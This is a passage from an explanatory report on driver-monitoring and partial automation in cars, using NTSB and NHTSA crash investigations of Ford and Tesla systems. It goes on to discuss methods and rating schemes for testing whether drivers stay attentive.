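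AttenD would have classed the driver as distracted 2.2 seconds and 73 m before impact. That was too late to stop but might have left time to swerve. In practice, its buffer would probably have emptied earlier, because Ford's system had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. But Ford's system treated each warning as over once he looked up. A system that kept a record of the first warning could have required a longer look at the road after the second, or slowed the car.

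### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

On 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h through a Philadelphia work zone with a 72 km/h limit. It hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down vehicle, and both other drivers died.

The driver could have seen the stopped car for at most about five seconds, because another vehicle ahead of her had just swerved out of the way. The Ford's combined radar and camera data did not show a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. Automatic braking needed a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the recorded confidence was 0. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

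The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal standard for impairment. The monitoring software recorded her gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the one picture the camera saved showed her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records showed no call or text at that moment, but they would not show most app use.

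Investigators put a volunteer in an identical car, seated in the same position as the driver. When the volunteer looked at a phone held above the wheel, the software consistently recorded the gaze as being on the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the direction of her gaze well enough, but not the distance to what she was looking at. Ford had not designed the system to detect drunkenness either.

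The two Ford crashes show different limits of gaze monitoring. In San Antonio, the software had enough information to recognise the distraction but applied a poor rule to it. In Philadelphia, the software classified looking at the phone as looking at the road, so a better rule about glances would not have helped. The software would have needed a view of the driver's hands or a way to recognise the phone.

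NTSB recommended that Ford add warnings for repeated short glances, make the system distinguish looks at the road from looks at objects between the driver and the road, and stop drivers from using BlueCruise when automatic braking is off. It also wants federal rules to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That finding is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about what Ford designed the system to do. WardsAuto reported that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had also opened an investigation.

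### The inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles or other things at emergency scenes. By the time it closed the inquiry in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use, looking for patterns among them.

NHTSA excluded about half of these crashes because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not on, or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the others, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance.

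In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of them for at least ten. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 300 m in ten seconds. In most of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver braked or steered at the last moment or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little.

In December 2023, while the inquiry was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot. The recall's software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks, particularly away from highways and near traffic lights. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

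NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 to examine whether the update had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, and was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash, so these crashes alone do not show that the update failed. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per kilometre before and after the update on similar roads.

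### Teslas that ran red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry that closely matches the example of the misread light. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. Some drivers complained that the car had displayed the wrong colour for the light or had not warned them what it was about to do.

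Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction. Errors that recur at one place are easier to fix than random ones. Local drivers can also learn to expect them, as the Mountain View driver did, but visitors won't know to.

NHTSA had counted at least 80 reported violations by December 2025 and was still investigating in November 2026, according to Osmonbekov's report that month. Two kinds of error in the complaints probably gave drivers different amounts of time to intervene.

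Some cars stopped at a red light and set off before it changed. If a car pulls away at 1.5 m/s² and the driver takes 2 seconds to brake, it moves only about 4 m before it stops again. That could put it on a pedestrian crossing, but usually not in the path of cross traffic. A car that never slows for the light is much harder to correct, because a driver who waits to see whether it will brake may run out of room to stop.

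### What explains the failures

Negligence is the most obvious explanation for these four crashes. One person was watching television, another was probably playing a game, a third was following a map on a screen, and the fourth was probably using a phone while drunk. In all but the Mountain View crash, the NTSB listed the driver's or operator's failure first in its statement of probable cause.

Negligence does not explain why similar lapses keep occurring in different people, including one who was paid to watch. Automation also contributed differently to each crash. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, and might well have crashed if he had been driving by hand. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash. Automation made that lapse easier, since it would be hard to keep up while steering by hand at 120 km/h. In Mountain View,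 automation created the danger by steering the car towards the barrier.

The car's perception failed in all four crashes, and each might have been prevented if it had worked better. Regulators can reasonably demand better perception, and Uber's revised software suggests that large improvements are possible. But a Level 2 system has a supervising driver because its maker expects it to miss things, so the perception failures don't explain why the drivers failed to supervise.

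These crashes offer less evidence than one might expect that misleading names and marketing cause drivers to supervise poorly. The Tempe operator had been trained, the Mountain View driver had complained about Autopilot's behaviour at the same location, and NTSB judged that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise's limits. NTSB cites a survey in which the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. But the highest figure was for users of General Motors' Super Cruise, a name that implies less automation than "Autopilot" does. Hands-free operation and long stretches without errors may shape drivers' beliefs more than a system's name does.

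The design of the person's task explains most of what the cases have in common. Each system let the person stop watching for long periods with little or no consequence, then depended on them to respond within seconds. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the Mountain View crash, makes a similar argument and calls for minimum requirements for how such cars interact with their drivers. Experiments on vigilance also support this explanation. This does not excuse the drivers, but a carmaker can change the task for every driver at once, whereas warnings and punishment have to work on each driver separately.

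### Who has paid for it

The NTSB's statements of probable cause do not assign legal blame, and US law bars their use in civil suits for damages, so prosecutors and juries reach their own conclusions. So far, prosecutors have charged drivers but not companies.

After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation. The Philadelphia driver faces charges of homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported after the NTSB's hearing in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

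In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at high speed and hit a car, killing two people. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at the time, so stopping was up to the driver. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

In a civil case in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver's Tesla was on Autopilot, and he had bent down for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

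In 2023, however, a California jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. In 2024, Tesla settled with the family of the Mountain View driver shortly before trial, on confidential terms. The outcomes so far do not establish a settled rule, but they show that a supervising driver can face prison for an error the car made first. A manufacturer's warning to pay attention may not protect it from paying damages.

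### The errors that drivers caught

Crash files leave out almost every occasion when supervision worked. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 dangerous errors, drivers correct 990, and the other ten end in crashes. An investigator who read the ten files might find a distracted driver in every one and conclude that people cannot supervise these cars, even though drivers caught 99% of the errors. The same ten files could come from a fleet whose drivers caught only ten of 20 errors.

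The Mountain View investigation is unusual because it found two times when the driver caught the error, as well as the time he didn't. NTSB found the two successes only because it searched a month of his commutes, and it noted that there may have been others. Three events at one place are far too few to estimate how often he would have caught the error, but they show that the same person, with the same knowledge, could supervise well one morning and fail four days later.

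Level 2 crashes are hard to count because manufacturers can report to NHTSA only the ones they learn about. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB called. The data Ford's cars sent to the company did not show whether an airbag had gone off.

From July 2021 to the end of 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars transmit much more information, and the company learned of 83% of its reported crashes that way. The NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably misses many crashes, so we can't tell from the totals whose drivers supervise better. A fair comparison would need complete crash counts, the distance driven with each system on similar roads, and a record of the errors drivers corrected in time.

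## Testing whether a system keeps its driver aware

When a carmaker claims its system keeps drivers attentive, it could mean that the camera reliably detects their eyes or that its cars crash less often. These claims need different evidence, which an assessor can sort into four levels.

| Level | Question | Typical test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Does the sensor measure correctly? | Drivers look at known targets, and researchers compare the recorded angle with the true one | Whether the driver took anything in |
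| Inference | Does the software judge attention correctly? | The software classifies recordings that people have labelled independently | Whether the driver will act |
| Response | Do drivers correct the car's errors in time? | The car makes an error without warning, in a simulator or on a track | How drivers behave after months of use |
| Crashes | Do fewer crashes happen? | Researchers compare crash or insurance records for many cars | Which part of the car or driver made the difference |

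A system that succeeds at one level can still fail at the next. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's software measured the direction of the driver's gaze well but classified looking at a phone as looking at the road. In the Volvo experiments, drivers whose eyes were on the road still hit the object in front of them. A monitor that gets drivers to respond faster in a simulator might not reduce crashes if drivers rely on its warnings and pick up their phones more often.

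Fewer crashes don't prove that drivers have become more attentive, because the car's automatic braking may have improved at the same time.

Deans and colleagues found industry standards that define terms for driver monitoring, but none for testing the systems or validating them on the road. An assessor therefore has to examine how each result was produced.

### Checking a gaze or brain decoder

Software that infers attention from gaze or EEG can score very differently depending on how researchers test it. An assessor should ask:

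- Did the researchers test it on people whose recordings it had not trained on? In the Tsinghua passenger experiment, balanced accuracy at identifying dangers fell from 85% to 65% with new people.
- Did they test it on a different day? Electrodes never sit in quite the same place twice, and the same person may be more tired.
- Did they test it on real roads? A simulator has no low sun and usually less vibration.
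- Could the software have made each decision at the time, using only earlier data? Researchers can check this by cutting off the recording at the moment of the decision and running the software again. The answer should not change.
- How many false alarms does it give per hour? A low error rate per decision can still mean many false alarms if the software makes several decisions a second.
- What happens when the sensor loses the driver? If a camera tracks the eyes 80% of the time and the software catches 90% of lapses during that time, it catches 72% of all lapses at best. The share is lower if lapses are more common when tracking fails, as they may be when a driver looks down at their lap.

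Results for each person are also worth asking for, because the average can be good even when the software does not work at all for a few people.

### Why 95% detection can mean 71% correct alarms

In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches 95% of inattentive periods and wrongly flags 2% of attentive ones, and drivers are inattentive in 5% of periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 500 are inattentive, and the monitor catches 475 of them. It also flags 190 of the 9,500 attentive periods. So 475 of its 665 alarms, or about 71%, are correct.

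The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often drivers are inattentive:

| Inattentive periods | Correct alarms per 10,000 periods | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |

So a monitor that makes drivers more attentive will also lower the share of its own alarms that are correct. An assessor can't rank two systems by that share unless their drivers were inattentive equally often. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. When drivers are inattentive in 5% of periods, this monitor classifies about 98% of periods correctly, but one that never gave an alarm would score 95%.

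The number of false alarms per hour also depends on how long each period lasts. If each lasts 10 seconds, an hour contains 342 attentive periods and the monitor gives nearly seven false alarms. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests a rate of one false alarm per 20 hours for each type of distraction. To meet that rate, this monitor could wrongly flag only about one attentive period in 6,800.

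### Pausing the simulator to ask what the driver knows

Gaze data cannot show what a driver understood, so researchers sometimes ask the driver. In a freeze probe, they pause the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "What colour was the light?" or "Was your car slowing down?" They compare the answers with the simulator's log. In the best-known version, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the questions cover what the driver perceived, what it meant and what will happen next.

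Researchers should allow for guessing. If 80% of drivers correctly report whether a light was red or green, and those who don't know guess right half the time, only 60% knew.

Freeze probes have other weaknesses. Drivers who expect a question about traffic lights will memorise traffic lights, so researchers need to vary the questions and the timing. A driver may also have noticed something and forgotten it by the time they answer. Probes interrupt the drive, which makes them impractical on a public road. A driver who correctly reports that the light is red may still be waiting for the car to brake, so a probe can't replace a test of what drivers do.

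### Errors that come without a warning

In a silent-failure test, the automation makes a mistake without alerting the driver, and researchers measure whether the driver corrects it. This is the closest experimental match to the misread traffic light.

At the University of Iowa, 24 drivers aged 25 to 55 supervised a simulated Level 2 car while sorting emails on a phone. Their pay depended partly on how many emails they handled correctly. The researchers told them to keep monitoring the road, but the car had no system to check whether they did. After about an hour in total, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a dead deer that the automation did not detect. The car reached it just under five seconds later. The three drivers who were slowest to look up hit the deer before they could take control.

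The researchers also sorted 30-second stretches of gaze data into four patterns, from disengaged to engaged. None of the drivers showed the engaged pattern just before the deer appeared. Software identified the patterns of drivers it hadn't been trained on with a balanced accuracy of 81 to 87%. But the patterns came from gaze data, so this result shows only that the software could recognise a pattern of looking, not whether drivers could respond, which the researchers tested with the deer.

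Three of the 24 drivers (12.5%) hit the deer, but with so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Even if nobody had hit it, the true rate could still have been as high as about 12%. The experiment is also a poor guide to how often drivers of production cars would crash, since few of them are paid to answer emails and most have some kind of driver monitor.

A better use of the method is to compare two groups of drivers who face the same failure, one with the monitor and one without. If 28% of drivers crash without the monitor, as in the Volvo experiments, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the monitor halved the crash rate.

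A test can truly surprise each driver only once, because most people watch more carefully after the first failure. The drive before that failure also has to be long and uneventful enough for the driver to trust the system. An hour is better than ten minutes, but still far shorter than the months of good performance an owner might experience.

### Timing the response

Hazard-response times are easy to report misleadingly. If nine drivers brake after 2 seconds and a tenth never brakes, the average among those who braked is still 2 seconds. Researchers should therefore report how many drivers did not respond and how long the slowest responses took.

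Testers also have to decide when to start measuring the driver's reaction time. When a car misreads a red light, the driver can't know right away that anything is wrong, so it is fairer to start where the car would normally have begun to brake. For gentle braking from 50 km/h, that is about 48 m before the line. The distance left when the driver brakes is more informative than the reaction time alone, because it determines whether the car can still stop.

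### Recording drivers for months

Researchers need long-term recordings to see how drivers behave once a system is no longer new to them. They fit cameras to people's cars and compare glances, phone use and hand position over weeks or months, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did with Volvo drivers. A carmaker can't observe these changes by testing people who first used the system that morning.

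However, these recordings contain few serious automation errors, which are when a driver's awareness matters most. If the automation made one such error every 5,000 km, 100 drivers who each covered 1,000 km with it on would encounter only about 20 in total. Researchers then have to find those errors in the video, including any the drivers didn't notice, so they mostly report glances, which show where drivers looked but not whether they would have intervened.

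### How Euro NCAP gives points

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP's star rating has given considerable weight to driver monitoring. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 25 points for driver monitoring and another five for controls that drivers can use without looking away from the road for long. Some points are for warning the driver and others for changing what the car does.

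| What the car detects | Points for warning | Points for the car's response |
|---|---|---|
| One look away lasting 3 to 4 s | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Repeated short looks away, such as 10 s in total within 30 s | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drowsiness, or impairment by alcohol or drugs | 1 | 3 |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for 1 to 2 s) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sleep (eyes closed for at least 3 s) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
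| Unresponsive driver | 0 | 2 |

The car's response determines 17.5 of the 25 points. When the driver is distracted, the car mainly has to give a collision warning or brake automatically at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in that time. The car has to switch to the earlier timing within a second of the driver looking away, long before it would give a distraction warning. This is a practical use of an attention signal, but it helps a driver who is not watching rather than keeping the driver aware.

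The monitoring must be on at the start of every journey and must not turn off with a single push of a button. If something like sunglasses or a hand on top of the steering wheel stops the system from working, the car must alert the driver within ten seconds.

Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which submits its own results at least two months before testing. Euro NCAP suggests using scripted behaviour to measure how many lapses the system detects, and ordinary driving to count false alarms. Its suggested detection rates are indicative, not pass marks, and are only 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep.

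The suggested amount of ordinary driving is 60 to 200 hours, split between day and night. At one false alarm per 20 hours, 60 hours should produce about three false alarms. A system with twice that rate would still have about a 15% chance of producing three or fewer, so a 60-hour test could miss the difference.

Laboratories then check a sample of the manufacturer's claims, as Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes. On a test track, a driver looks at the road for four seconds, then at a chosen spot such as the glovebox, and the laboratory times the warning. In some tests the driver turns their head ("owl" movements), and in others they mostly move their eyes ("lizard" movements). The driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses.

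Testers also drive each car on public roads and note needless warnings. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, these drives take place in several European countries. In a British survey reported in Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, 82% of drivers said driver-assistance features made them feel safer, but almost a quarter found the features distracting, irritating or intrusive, and some of those drivers switched them off.

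### What the European tests leave out

The track tests take place without rain and never towards or away from direct sun, so they exclude the low sun that can interfere with both the road-facing and the driver-facing camera. They include a phone held in front of the windscreen, but only to the left or right of the driver's central view, so they don't cover a driver who holds a phone straight ahead, as the Philadelphia driver may have done.

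Test drivers normally keep adaptive cruise control and lane centring off during these checks. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out a separate grade for cars with those features on. It caps the credit for assistance at the car's driver engagement score, so a car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement is credited with 60. Driver monitoring accounts for only a quarter of the engagement score, and a system can earn 10 of the 100 engagement points by having "assist" in its name.

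This grade does not count directly towards the star rating. But if a car offers assisted driving and scores below 50% for either monitoring or cooperation with the driver's steering and braking, it gets none of the 25 monitoring points in that rating.

These checks of the monitor mostly test measurement, inference and the car's reaction. None of them measures what an ordinary driver has understood or whether that driver would catch a silent error.

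Star ratings are an even weaker measure of driver monitoring, because they combine it with crash protection and much else. According to Euro NCAP (2026), three of the four cars in its September results earned five stars with standard equipment, although two of these scored only 66% for Safe Driving. That category covers driver monitoring along with features such as seat-belt reminders and speed-limit recognition. Strubreiter (2026) reported in *SUV im Crashtest* that nine of ten SUVs earned five stars in the next round of results, in December, and the Nissan Leaf earned four.

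A rating can also go out of date. After Euro NCAP tested the Deepal S07 in 2024, the manufacturer changed the car so that drivers could permanently turn off distraction alerts, which Euro NCAP criticised. An assessor should check that the car on sale has the same software as the car that was tested.

### The American safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates how well a Level 2 system guards against misuse rather than how well it drives. For a good rating, the car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands and slow to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. The driver must start or confirm every automated lane change. The system must also be unavailable above 80 mph (129 km/h) or when automatic emergency braking is off.

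IIHS runs several trials of each test and gives some areas more weight than others, as IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* explains. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists results for 14 systems in cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. These are some of them:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
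|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |

No system got a good mark for monitoring, and only Ford's two got an acceptable one. Yet BlueCruise, one of the two, rated the San Antonio driver attentive while he was mostly looking at a screen. Two crashes can't show that the mark was wrong, but they do show that a relatively good mark guarantees little. BlueCruise's overall rating was poor partly because of its marks for other safeguards, including a poor one for letting drivers use it with safety features switched off. The NTSB later asked Ford to fix this.

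The ratings describe older software, such as Tesla versions that predate the December 2023 recall. They also assess a car's design and don't measure how owners behave. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed in highway conditions, and Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grade covers highways and roads between towns. A car could therefore do well in both without anyone testing whether its driver would notice the system misreading a traffic light in town.

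### What crash and insurance data can show

IIHS considers partial automation a convenience feature and sees "no evidence that it makes driving safer". This does not mean that it has no effect, because a real effect could be hard to detect. If there is one crash per million kilometres, a study would need about 350 million km with the automation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. The 200 million hands-free kilometres that BMW reports would not be enough.

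Large numbers do not help if the comparison is unfair. Drivers use partial automation mostly where driving is easy, and motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. In this invented example, automation makes crashes 20% more common on both kinds of road:

| | Crashes per million km, manual | Crashes per million km, automated |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Town | 2.5 | 3.0 |
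| All driving | 1.9 | 0.84 |

If 90% of automated driving but only 30% of manual driving takes place on motorways, where crash rates are lower, automation can appear to cut crashes by more than half even if it raises the crash rate on both motorways and other roads. Comparing crash rates on the same type of road removes this error, but the comparison may still favour automation if drivers switch it off in heavy rain or dense traffic.

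Cars with partial automation also tend to be newer and to have automatic emergency braking, so comparing them with all cars credits the automation with the effects of the braking. A better comparison is between versions of the same model with and without the automation, provided their other safety features are the same. Even then, people who pay extra for the option may drive differently from those who don't.

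Insurance records cover many cars, but they normally show what equipment a car has, not whether it was in use at the time of a crash. If owners use the automation for a fifth of their driving, and it prevents a quarter of the crashes that would otherwise happen in that fifth, total claims fall by only about 5%, assuming crash risk is otherwise even across their driving. Researchers could easily miss an effect that small, or mistake a small difference between people who buy the automation and people who don't for an effect of the automation.

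Carmakers' published crash rates have an advantage over insurance data because carmakers know when their systems were on. But they have the same problems with differences in roads, weather and other equipment. An assessor also needs to know what counts as a crash. If a carmaker counts only crashes that fire the airbags and compares them with all crashes reported to the police, its cars will look safer than they are. A crash should still count against the automation if the driver took control a second before impact.

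A carmaker could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which cars get a change to its monitoring. It might send half of its cars a software update that warns drivers after three seconds of looking away, and leave the other half at five. With enough cars, the two groups would have similar drivers, roads and weather, so a clear difference in crashes over all their driving would be good evidence that the earlier warning caused it.
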